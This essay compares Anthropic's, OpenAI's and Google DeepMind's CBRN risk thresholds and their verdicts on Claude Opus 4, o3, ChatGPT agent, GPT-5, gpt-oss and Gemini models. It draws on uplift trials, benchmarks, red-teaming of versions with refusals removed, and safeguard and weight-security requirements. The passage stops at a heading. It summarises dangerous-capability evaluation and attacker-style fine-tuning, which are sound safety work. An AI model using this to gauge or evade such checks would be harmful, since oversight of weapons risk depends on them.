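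Their scores for Google DeepMind probably apply to version 3.0 of its framework, because they include credit for covering harmful manipulation, which version 2.0 did not cover. But the criticism of a single level applies equally to the CBRN threshold in version 2.0.

Neither comparison can show that the thresholds are equivalent. Gupta and colleagues record whether a criterion is present, but two companies can both require "material uplift" while measuring it from baselines of 2% and 5%. A high score from Stelling and colleagues would mean that a company had defined its threshold clearly, regardless of the level at which it set that threshold.

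### Which threshold a model would reach first

Most of the differences that could change whether a model meets a threshold make CBRN uplift 1 the hardest of the three to reach. The attacker in Google DeepMind's definition has less money than the one in Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's baseline includes today's web, which is presumably more useful than the web of 2021 or 2023. Its definition also requires an increased ability to cause mass casualties, whereas OpenAI's covers only creating the threat, and help with a single stage is enough under Anthropic's fuller definition. Going by the wording alone, a model that was steadily improving in biology would probably reach CBRN-3 and High before CBRN uplift 1.

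It is less clear whether High or CBRN-3 is easier to reach. OpenAI's older baseline makes High easier to reach, but a strict reading of "enables" makes it harder. A model that significantly helped novices, but left nearly all of them unable to finish making a weapon, could meet CBRN-3 and fall short of High.

This ordering may be wrong. Google DeepMind set its CCLs conservatively, so they may be lower than the wording suggests. If its experts treat modest help as "substantial", they could place a model at the CCL before OpenAI's experts would call it High. The adjectives are so vague that experts' readings of them could cancel out the differences in the more precise clauses.

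Under the wording of the thresholds, if Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with a basic background produce biological weapons, OpenAI would have had good reason to rate it High, while Google DeepMind could still have placed it below the CCL. Anthropic never established that the model could do this, so the comparison also depends on how each company would have interpreted the test results.

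### What crossing each threshold requires

All three companies require protections against misuse before a model's general release. Anthropic's conditions are the most detailed. Its seven criteria for ASL-3 deployment include red-teaming, rapid repair of weaknesses and rules for trusted users. The red-teaming must show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe, "relative to other available tools".

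The threshold uses a different baseline. In the invented example, Anthropic would judge the model's capability against the 2% or 3% of novices who could succeed with the resources of 2023. It could judge a leak in the safeguards against the 5% who could succeed with other companies' chatbots. As those chatbots improve, the deployment standard becomes easier to meet, while the threshold stays fixed.

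OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can argue that the model reliably refuses, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. It describes its list of possible measures as illustrative. Google DeepMind develops safeguards case by case and tests them against a safety case. At all three companies, people inside the company make the final decision about whether the protections are good enough.

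The protections can also be narrower than the threshold. CBRN-3 covers four kinds of weapon, but Anthropic said the real-time classifiers on Claude Opus 4 initially covered only biological ones. The company was considering whether to extend them.

The security requirements differ more. ASL-3 security has to protect the model's weights against terrorist organisations, organised cybercriminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not against states that target Anthropic specifically. Version 2.2 of the policy, issued the month of the launch, also excluded all sophisticated insiders, whereas the previous version had excluded only those compromised by a state. To meet the standard, Anthropic required a second person to approve each employee's access and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, which makes it hard to steal a large file unnoticed. By then 5.2%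 of its staff worked in security or related roles.

OpenAI requires practices such as strict access limits, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits for a High model, but does not specify which attackers they must stop. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's definition of sufficient security a score of 10%. Google DeepMind's scored 75%, largely because it ties each threshold to one of RAND's security levels and explains the choice.

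Google DeepMind recommends RAND's security level 2 for CBRN uplift 1, one level below its recommendation for a model that could substantially speed up AI research. Low-resourced attackers may be unlikely to steal the weights, but better-equipped thieves could steal and publish them, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop some of these better-equipped thieves.

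The verdicts therefore had different practical consequences. Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4. When Google DeepMind released Deep Think, its security already matched RAND's level 2, so the company would not have had to do more to protect the weights even if it had found that the model had reached the CCL.

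## The evidence behind the three CBRN verdicts

Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" have a definite meaning only when a company applies them to test results. Each company read its results differently because Anthropic had to rule out CBRN-3, OpenAI could weigh all the evidence, and Google DeepMind looked at its alert threshold before the critical capability level.

### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4

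Anthropic lets a model stay under the ASL-2 standard only if its capabilities are "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, a distance it does not quantify. Its Frontier Red Team tests the model and writes a report, and its Alignment Stress Testing team writes a critique of that report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read both before they decide.

For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic tested several snapshots, which are versions saved at different points in training. Some did better in biology and others in programming. Anthropic reported every snapshot's scores, so a worrying result could not be left out because the final version scored lower.

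The most direct evidence of uplift came from a planning trial. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Two outside firms, SepalAI and Mercor, supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic reported uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53 times, though every participant made critical errors.

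Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable and thought that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic concluded that it was too close to that threshold to rule out the need for ASL-3.

This caution was reasonable because the groups were so small. The averages for the control group and the Claude Opus 4 group each had a margin of 13 points. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same score of 63% would have meant an uplift of about 2.9 times, just above the threshold.

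The upper line, five times the control group's score, may have been impossible to reach. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out that it would require a score of 125%. If scores stopped at 100%, even perfect plans would have shown an uplift of only 4 times. Anthropic also gave an alternative upper line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also out of reach, since it required a score of 105%. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, but on the most natural reading the trial could clear a model but could not show that one had crossed CBRN-3.

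Anthropic set lines for most of its other biology tests as well:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times acceptable; 5 times or more a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
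| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| DNA design task | Complete success in at least one case | Not reached | Not reached |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close to human level on three |
| Red-teaming by Deloitte | No fixed line | Substantially more risk in some parts of the process | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |

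The results were mixed. Claude Opus 4 scored above the rule-in line on one of the long virology tasks, which Anthropic developed with Deloitte, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the contractor Signature Science. On the questions about biological weapons, it did slightly worse than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 18. Anthropic considers those scores unreliable because people graded the answers. The virology questions with images could not distinguish between the models because Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2, had already beaten the experts on them.

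Anthropic therefore treated its lines as guides. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on a test with a rule-in line of 80%, but Anthropic did not declare that the model had reached CBRN-3. It said only that the result increased its concern. It also gave weight to reports from its outside red-teamers, several of whom found the model qualitatively different from any they had tested before.

The verdict on Claude Sonnet 4 also required judgement. The model scored in the middle zone on both long virology tasks, where Anthropic's scheme calls for additional evaluation. Anthropic still ruled out the need for ASL-3, because the trial had shown much less uplift than with Claude Opus 4 and Deloitte had found the model similar to Claude Sonnet 3.7. But the trial used an earlier snapshot that was probably less capable than the final version, so the figure of 1.70 may be too low. Anthropic planned further tests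 and did not expect them to change the verdict. Someone who interpreted "sufficiently far away" more strictly could have placed both models under ASL-3.

### A decision made before the tests

After launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, and before it had these results, Anthropic decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before a model required them, and it expected to need practice in running them.

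Claude Opus 4 would thus have received the ASL-3 safeguards even with weaker scores. The evidence for its greater ability comes from the test results, above all its lead over Claude Sonnet 4 in the trial and on the virology tasks.

The public evidence is also almost entirely about biology, although CBRN-3 covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons too. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it has worked since February 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The agency shares only high-level results with Anthropic, which does not publish them.

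To release Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic also had to rule out the need for ASL-4, which concerns models that could help state weapons programmes. On questions about unusual and creative biology, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41, a difference well within the margin of error. In four of six computational biology tests, every model scored clearly below the rule-out line. An outside expert spent two days testing whether the models could help specialists design new threats, and found Claude Opus 4 about as capable as a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 without safeguards. Anthropic called the creative biology test weak evidence, but all three sets of results supported ruling out ASL-4, and that verdict was better supported than the one on ASL-3.

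### OpenAI's three similar models

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that a model is not High and recommend no further action if none of the automated tests reaches its preset score (the indicative threshold). OpenAI does not have to show that the model is far below High. It says it will start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, before any formal decision.

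OpenAI first applied this version of its framework to o3 and the smaller o4-mini, in April 2025. In their system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that the Safety Advisory Group had found both to be below High. It also wrote that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected models to cross the threshold soon. The models could already help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, which OpenAI regarded as a limited risk because experts know so much to begin with.

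Three months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High. The results in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) were close to those of o3:

- On long questions covering five stages in the creation of a biological threat, both models scored above 20% at every stage when they could browse the web.
- On 350 virology questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models. All the models, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%.
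- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, ChatGPT agent had the highest score, but it remained below the median of 42% among 19 scientists with doctorates.
- On questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, every model beat 63%, a score that only a fifth of the experts exceeded. None reached the 80% that the experts achieved by consensus.

The test on laboratory procedures shows how little the scores explain why OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High but not o3. In April, OpenAI reported a score of 43% for a version of o3 with browsing and without refusals, one point above the median expert. By July, it had lowered that figure after removing more of the cases in which the model might have found the answers online. On the figures available at the time of each decision, o3 had beaten the median expert and ChatGPT agent had not.

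Outside testers found a larger difference. Eight SecureBio staff members used a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse requests. They judged it about as capable as o3 on tasks where searching and comparing several sources helped little, and more capable on tasks where it helped more. They considered this ability new in kind and particularly useful to a malicious person. ChatGPT agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5.

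That comparison favours ChatGPT agent, because SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, and almost any model of equal ability would do better than o3 on them. For another test, SecureBio chose 15 questions that o3 usually failed, and ChatGPT agent failed them too. It scored below o3 on two further tests, apparently because the product had changed during the testing and begun to answer after a single short step.

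OpenAI reported no controlled trial with novices. It invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with the model and estimate how much it would help various users. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They thought it could significantly help people with laboratory experience, such as graduate students. They thought an undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills and judgement, and that the model's mistakes could delay even a semi-experienced person by months. They saw the real threat as a resourceful, persistent novice.

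On this evidence, OpenAI could have kept ChatGPT agent below High, because most of the experts' praise concerned users with more training than the novice described in the threshold. OpenAI's stated reason for calling it High was that a series of small improvements could take a model past the threshold even if no single one looked important. Its earlier models had been on the cusp, and ChatGPT agent was somewhat better.

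This is a good reason to act at some point, but it does not show when a model crosses the threshold, and it would have supported a High verdict on o3 nearly as well.

GPT-5 makes the point more strongly. SecureBio ran its tests ten times on both o3 and gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, and OpenAI published the averages:

| SecureBio test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
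| Virology | 42.0% | 41.4% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 58.3% | 53.7% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 49.2% | 48.0% | 32.4% |
| Very hard general biology | 44.1% | 47.6% | Not given |

The newer model scored slightly below o3 on three tests and slightly above it on one. On a long virology task, using versions that did not refuse, the newer model scored 0.825 and o3 scored 0.830. SecureBio's red-teamers also found the two models broadly similar. On OpenAI's questions about practical knowledge, o3 was still the best model.

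The differences between versions of one model were larger. On the human pathogens test, the version of gpt-5-thinking trained not to refuse scored 42.9%, almost 11 points below the ordinary version. That training seems to have reduced the model's ability, though it is supposed to reveal it in full. On one of Anthropic's virology tasks, the final models also did better than the versions without safety training. An error of almost 11 points could hide a real difference between o3 and GPT-5 or create a false one.

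For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a test called TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures they had used in the laboratory, changed them so that nobody could look them up, and wrote three questions about errors in each. OpenAI set an indicative threshold of 36.4%, the score at the 80th percentile of 12 other experts. OpenAI called no other figure an indicative threshold in its reports on the biology tests of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. GPT-5 scored highest of the models, one percentage point ahead of o3.

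When OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in August, it described the model as still "on the cusp" and did not claim that it was clearly more dangerous than o3. It said the classification was primarily to prepare the organisation for later, more capable updates. In April, OpenAI had placed models on the cusp below High, so its policy towards borderline models had changed more than the models' measured ability.

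ChatGPT agent's ability to combine many sources may justify its verdict, but it doesn't explain GPT-5's verdict well, because SecureBio found GPT-5 similar to o3 across the board. The state of OpenAI's safeguards is a more likely explanation. The company said in April that it was intensifying its investment in them, and by the summer it had safeguards ready to activate.

### A model that OpenAI judged to be below High

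In August 2025, the month it launched GPT-5, OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Anyone could download the model, remove its refusals and train it further, so tests on the released version would have revealed little about the risk. OpenAI therefore tried to modify the model as an attacker would.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its open-weight model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web during training. The resulting version still did worse than o3. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High even after this training. The unmodified model had not reached the indicative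 thresholds for High either.

This was a demanding attempt to rule High out, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. But the conclusion that gpt-oss is below High rests on its doing worse than o3, so it holds only if o3 is safely below High. OpenAI had described o3 as on the cusp of High in April, and in the same month as the gpt-oss release it applied High safeguards to GPT-5, whose biology scores were much the same as o3's.

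The two decisions are consistent if the gap between gpt-oss and o3 was large, or if OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High mainly to prepare for future updates. However, preparation also matters for an open model, because outsiders can keep improving the weights they have downloaded. OpenAI can add safeguards to GPT-5 later, but it cannot recall those weights.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what was already available. It ran its biology tests on other open models, and on most tests at least one of these models scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues therefore thought the model might raise the biological capabilities of open models marginally, without substantially advancing the frontier. This judgement about marginal risk supports releasing the model, but it is not evidence of whether the model was High, since several open models could all have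 been above the threshold.

### How Google DeepMind reached its alert threshold

Google DeepMind ran its full set of tests on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think because the model was very different from the versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro it had tested before. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard questions from many disciplines, Deep Think scored 34.8%, against 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 20.3% for o3.

The CBRN tests began with multiple-choice questions from three public sources: an early version of SecureBio's virology test, three parts of a benchmark on laboratory skills, and a set of questions on knowledge related to biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind shuffled the answer choices over 100 runs so that a model could not gain from favoring the first option. Deep Think beat the best earlier Gemini model on every benchmark. The company uses these questions only to rule danger out.

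It then asked the model open-ended questions, each about one step in a longer process, and experts judged the answers for accuracy, completeness and practical usefulness. Some were questions a beginner might ask, and others would have challenged someone with a doctorate and years of experience. The questions covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while outside testers handled chemistry. Deep Think often gave more detailed answers than earlier models, and sometimes more accurate ones.

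For Deep Think, Google DeepMind added red-teaming by eight internal and seven external experts, who worked through selected scenarios from the point of view of a low-resourced attacker. The company then surveyed them on how much the model would raise such an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the chance of success without the model varied, but they agreed that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.

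Google DeepMind concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold mainly from this survey and the model's general capabilities. It published neither the experts' estimates nor a score that marks the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether Deep Think had just reached it or was far beyond it.

Independent groups also tested Deep Think with their own methods, but they had only interim results at its release. They found better planning and some specific, usable technical ability, along with inconsistencies and mistakes. They had concluded overall that earlier Gemini models could not turn knowledge into complete, error-free procedures, and they saw some of the same limitations in Deep Think.

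The evidence was thus enough for an alert, and Google DeepMind said it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the CCL. The company's internal governance body, the Responsibility and Safety Council, reviewed the safety case for the new mitigations before the launch. In November, the company concluded that the model had not reached the CCL.

Google DeepMind judges separately whether a model is close to a CBRN threshold and whether it may have crossed it. Anthropic and OpenAI each had a single CBRN threshold at issue, so a model in either position got the same label. An alert threshold lets a company act on a warning without suggesting that the model has the dangerous capability. In August the distinction made little practical difference, because Google DeepMind added its mitigations immediately.

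### The same evidence under different rules

| | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4) | OpenAI (ChatGPT agent and GPT-5) | Google DeepMind (Deep Think) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Stronger safeguards unless the model is sufficiently far below the threshold | Holistic judgement, informed by indicative thresholds | Alert threshold first, CCL afterwards |
| Published cut-offs | For most tests, but none was decisive alone | One indicative threshold; experts' scores on other tests | None |
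| Human participants | Controlled planning trial with 8 to 10 people per group | Seven experts rated ChatGPT agent; no controlled trial reported | Survey of 15 experts; no controlled trial reported |
| Outside testers | Deloitte, SecureBio and others | SecureBio for both models; Signature Science for ChatGPT agent | Unnamed specialist groups, with interim results |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Responsibility and Safety Council |

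Only Anthropic measured what people without specialist skills did with the model and compared their results with a control group's. The experts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated how much the model would help somebody else. Such estimates can cover the whole process, including laboratory work that a written plan leaves out, but they depend on how well experts can imagine being beginners.

All three companies tested their models on SecureBio's virology questions, but not always in the same format. Anthropic used the hardest format, in which a model has to select every correct answer and no wrong one. Google DeepMind used an earlier version in which the model picks a single answer. OpenAI used a single-answer version for ChatGPT agent and switched to the harder format for GPT-5 on SecureBio's advice. The human comparison score was 40% in OpenAI's easier format and 22.1% in the harder one,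 so a model's percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the format. Because models from all three companies had outscored the human experts, the test could no longer distinguish a model near the threshold from one beyond it.

The companies also used different laboratory questions. Anthropic used four parts of the public benchmark, and Google DeepMind used three. OpenAI used one of those parts and removed the answer choices, which made it harder.

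The test results cannot be compared directly, so it is better to apply each company's rule to another company's evidence. OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case. It was on the cusp of a threshold, which is hard to describe as "sufficiently far away", so Anthropic's rule would probably have required the stronger safeguards for o3 in April, three months before OpenAI first applied its own stronger safeguards to ChatGPT agent.

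Claude Opus 4 is harder to place on OpenAI's scale, partly because Anthropic released it in May, between OpenAI's verdicts on o3 and ChatGPT agent. In April, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group left a borderline model below High, and it might have done the same with Claude Opus 4. By July it was treating a borderline model as High. Ho and Berg considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had placed o4-mini below High. But they meant general capability, and they pointed out that nobody knew how o4-mini would do in Anthropic's planning trial.

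Claude Opus 4 would probably have reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold. Deloitte found that the model substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, which closely resembles what Google DeepMind's experts said about Deep Think. Deloitte also found errors that would have stopped many real attackers, which suggests that Google DeepMind would have either left open whether the model had reached the CCL or found that it had not.

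### Whether the tests measure real risk

All of this assumes that the test results are evidence of how dangerous the models are. Ho and Berg examined the biological risk tests of eight AI companies in June 2025, shortly after the launch of Claude Opus 4, and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons.

Ho and Berg first objected to the benchmarks, meaning automatically graded questions. These made up about 40% of the biological tests at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. Low scores would have been reassuring, but by mid-2025 models had reached or passed expert level on nearly all the public benchmarks, and high scores are ambiguous. Ho and Berg took SecureBio's virology test most seriously because it covers practical problems whose solutions are not on the internet.

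They also objected to secrecy. Companies have good reason to withhold details that could help an attacker, but Ho and Berg doubted that this explained every omission. The range of possible scores in Anthropic's trial, for example, would not help one. A company also has an incentive to run weak tests or report too little, since a dangerous result means extra work and delay. Ho and Berg would have more trust in tests by outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

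Sceptics of AI-driven biological risk argue that laboratory skill comes from practice and that an attacker would also need equipment and materials. None of the tests that Ho and Berg examined measured laboratory skill directly, and the tests covered access to equipment marginally at best. But Ho and Berg thought sceptics might be exaggerating both obstacles. Virologists do not treat manual skill as much more important than other difficulties, and many people already have access to laboratories.

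Despite these criticisms, Ho and Berg thought that Anthropic had been largely right to activate ASL-3. The tests made it plausible that the model was dangerous, without showing that it was, and Anthropic's rule required only plausibility. The same criticisms are more damaging to a verdict that a model has crossed a threshold or is safely below it, so they bear on OpenAI's decision in April to leave o3 below High.

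The later tests addressed some of these objections. TroubleshootingBench used procedures that were not online, and Google DeepMind's red-teaming of Deep Think went well beyond multiple-choice questions, but neither put a novice in a laboratory. Google DeepMind acknowledged that real attempts are prone to failure and require restricted materials and specialised skills. OpenAI, by contrast, stressed that its results were a lower bound, because better prompting or further training might bring out abilities its tests had missed.

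Anthropic's fullest reply to sceptics was *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025). The company agreed that written plans are imperfect proxies for real attacks, which also depend on practical skill, materials and persistence, but argued that the planning trial still showed that a model could plausibly give a non-expert better help than the internet. A similar experiment in 2023 had found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without AI. Anthropic attributed the change to models having improved greatly since then.

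Anthropic also described a small laboratory study from 2024. Eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. The group with Claude showed no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well. The company took this as a hint that practical skill may be less of an obstacle than many people think.

That result is weaker evidence for concern than it seems. If beginners do well with the internet alone, laboratory skill is a weaker barrier, but a model also has less to add, and CBRN-3 depends on what the model adds. The procedures were also simple, and a model could help much more with a harder task. With eight participants, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

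By then Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. Ho and Berg had also called for such studies, but warned that they can mislead in both directions. A study that gives novices a working laboratory and a fairly easy task may overstate how much a model would help an attacker starting from nothing, while a study of only a few weeks may understate what a determined group could do with the same model in a year.

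## What happened when the definitions changed

When a company rewrites a threshold while its models are improving, outsiders can check whether its verdicts change with the models or with the wording. Google DeepMind rewrote its CBRN threshold in September 2025 and soon afterwards reported lower verdicts. Anthropic's verdicts became firmer after it rewrote its own threshold in February 2026.

### Google DeepMind's new threshold

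In version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, CBRN uplift 1 depended on how much a model increased a low-resourced actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. In version 3.0, dated 22 September 2025, the level applies to a model that helps attackers with low or medium resources, in a set of scenarios the company uses for reference, enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The baseline is still a world without generative AI.

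One of the two main changes, including attackers with medium resources, makes the level easier to reach because they can pay for things that poorer attackers cannot. The other, requiring expected harm, probably makes it harder. Expected harm is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do, so Google DeepMind has to consider how many people would try, how many would succeed and how much harm each success would cause. It drew its scenarios and harm estimates from published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. It calls the estimates "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data.

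Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind had sharpened its definitions of critical capability levels (CCLs) to identify the threats that warrant "the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies". That sounds like a narrower category than before. They added that Google still applies some mitigations before a model reaches a CCL.

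### How a large uplift can add little expected harm

Suppose ten people per decade attempt a two-stage attack. A model raises the share who complete the first stage from 20% to 40% but makes no difference to the second stage. The harm it adds depends on how many people complete the second stage and how many would die in a successful attack.

| Chance of completing the second stage (invented) | Deaths per successful attack (invented) | Expected deaths per decade without the model | With the model | Added by the model |
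|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 in 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |

In every row, the model doubles the success rate at the first stage, which doubles the chance of a complete attack. But in the first row almost nobody gets through the second stage, so the doubling adds only two expected deaths per decade. A company that looks at the attacker's ability might call the doubling substantial and place the model at the CCL, while one that looks at expected harm could place the same model well below it.

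The new wording is not always more lenient. If a successful attack would kill a million people, the same tiny chance of success adds 2,000 expected deaths, more than in the second row, where half of the attackers get through. Including attackers with medium resources also moves the estimate from the first row towards the second if they have a better chance at the second stage.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the revised verdict on Deep Think

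In August 2025, Google DeepMind could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CCL. In November, the company reported that further analysis had confirmed the model was below it. It also reported that its new model, Gemini 3 Pro, had not reached even the alert threshold.

Gemini 3 Pro's biology benchmark scores do not explain the lower verdict. It did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of laboratory skills, with a notable gain over Deep Think on DNA cloning questions. Its score on SecureBio's virology test did not change significantly.

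The tests that were closer to real use were more reassuring:

- On open-ended questions, the model's answers were mostly accurate but added little to what is on the web. They lacked the detail that an attacker with low or medium resources would need, and most of the uplift was in time saved.
- Expert red-teamers found minimal uplift over the web for all four kinds of weapon. The nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable, but they contained little that was new.
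- Outside testers of chemical and biological risks thought the model might save time for people with technical training. For people with less training it was of minimal use and sometimes made things worse.
- Outside testers of radiological and nuclear risks rated the potential for misuse as "moderate", the second of four grades, and found the answers too incomplete to give significant uplift.

Google DeepMind also took account of preliminary results from a laboratory trial with novices, which had included the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

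In August, by contrast, red-teamers had found that Deep Think gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Gemini 3 Pro may have been less helpful to an attacker, despite its benchmark scores, but the way the company tested its models may also have affected the results. For Gemini 3 Pro, each stage of a scenario came with a short summary of what the internet alone could provide, and the experts tried to get more than that from the model. The experts who tested Deep Think had disagreed about how well an attacker would do without it. If they had no such summary, some of them may have overestimated the model's uplift because they underestimated what an attacker could find on the web.

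### Better calibration or a raised bar

Google DeepMind describes its updated framework as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". It says it used to focus mainly on a model's capability in isolation and now assesses the additional harm more directly.

This view has considerable support. A threshold based on ability alone can flag a model that makes one stage easier even though a later stage still stops nearly everyone. The outside testers, who used their own methods, agreed with the company that Gemini 3 Pro gave little useful help. In August, the company had said that it needed further study before it could decide about Deep Think, so a negative finding was always one of the likely outcomes. It also kept its CBRN mitigations on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, and it would have had little reason to do so if it had changed the definition to avoid safeguards.

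But Google DeepMind also seems to have raised the CCL, in which case the alert threshold below it could rise too. The company connects its verdict on Gemini 3 Pro to the updated framework. It didn't publish how the model would have been rated under version 2.0, and it didn't put a number on "severe scale". In April 2026, it added a lower level for CBRN attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". It would have had less need for this level if version 3.0 had already covered such attacks.

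The evidence for a raised threshold is stronger for Gemini 3 Pro than for Deep Think. Google DeepMind cites the new definition as part of its explanation for Gemini 3 Pro. It attributes the revised verdict on Deep Think to "subsequent analysis" without specifying which definition it applied, so new evidence alone could explain that change.

A threshold can be both better matched to real harm and harder to reach, and I think the evidence fits that combination best.

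The level at which each threshold is set matters most when comparing the three scales. A Gemini model below the new alert threshold could still be High on OpenAI's scale, because OpenAI's threshold does not specify how much harm would follow.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in the same months

Anthropic left its policy unchanged between May 2025 and February 2026, so its decisions from those months show what happens when models improve but the policy's wording stays the same. It released Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 in May 2025. It released that model's successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, under ASL-3 in September, and Claude Opus 4.5 under ASL-3 in November.

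According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 against both the ASL-3 and the ASL-4 thresholds, and ran the final rounds on the released version. Anthropic concentrated on biology and ran no chemical tests. Google DeepMind ran its full tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and made only limited checks on the final one, but its testing covered all four kinds of weapon.

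OpenAI also kept its wording and continued to treat its new reasoning models as High in biology, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. TokenFeed's *OpenAI's Fastest Model Is Now a Biosecurity Concern* reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in 2026, was the first of OpenAI's faster "Instant" models to be rated High in biology and chemistry.

Google DeepMind was therefore the only one of the three to lower its verdicts. This does not show that it was wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI had applied their safeguards as a precaution and could leave them in place without deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind returned to the question it had left open in August and published an answer, with few details of its analysis.

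### Anthropic's thresholds for known and novel weapons

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) replaced CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2.

Anthropic defines CB-1, which concerns known weapons, as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The attacker and the degree of help are the same as in CBRN-3, but CB-1 leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, requires the weapon to be potentially catastrophic, and no longer treats help with producing a weapon as enough. Going by the wording, CB-1 should be slightly harder to reach than CBRN-3.

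CB-2 concerns novel weapons. In February, it covered models that could significantly help attackers such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" make and use weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

The consequences of crossing a threshold changed too. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models at CB-1, and to extend them to a wider range of uses for models at CB-2. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists these among the commitments Anthropic will keep whatever its competitors do. Anthropic recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, including security at roughly RAND's level 4 for CB-2, but says it cannot commit to them on its own. It still uses "ASL-3" for its existing safeguards, but it has stopped drawing up fixed lists of controls for future models because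 it found them "overly rigid". CB-2 therefore does not trigger an ASL-4 standard, which CBRN-4 was meant to do.

### The verdict on Claude Mythos Preview

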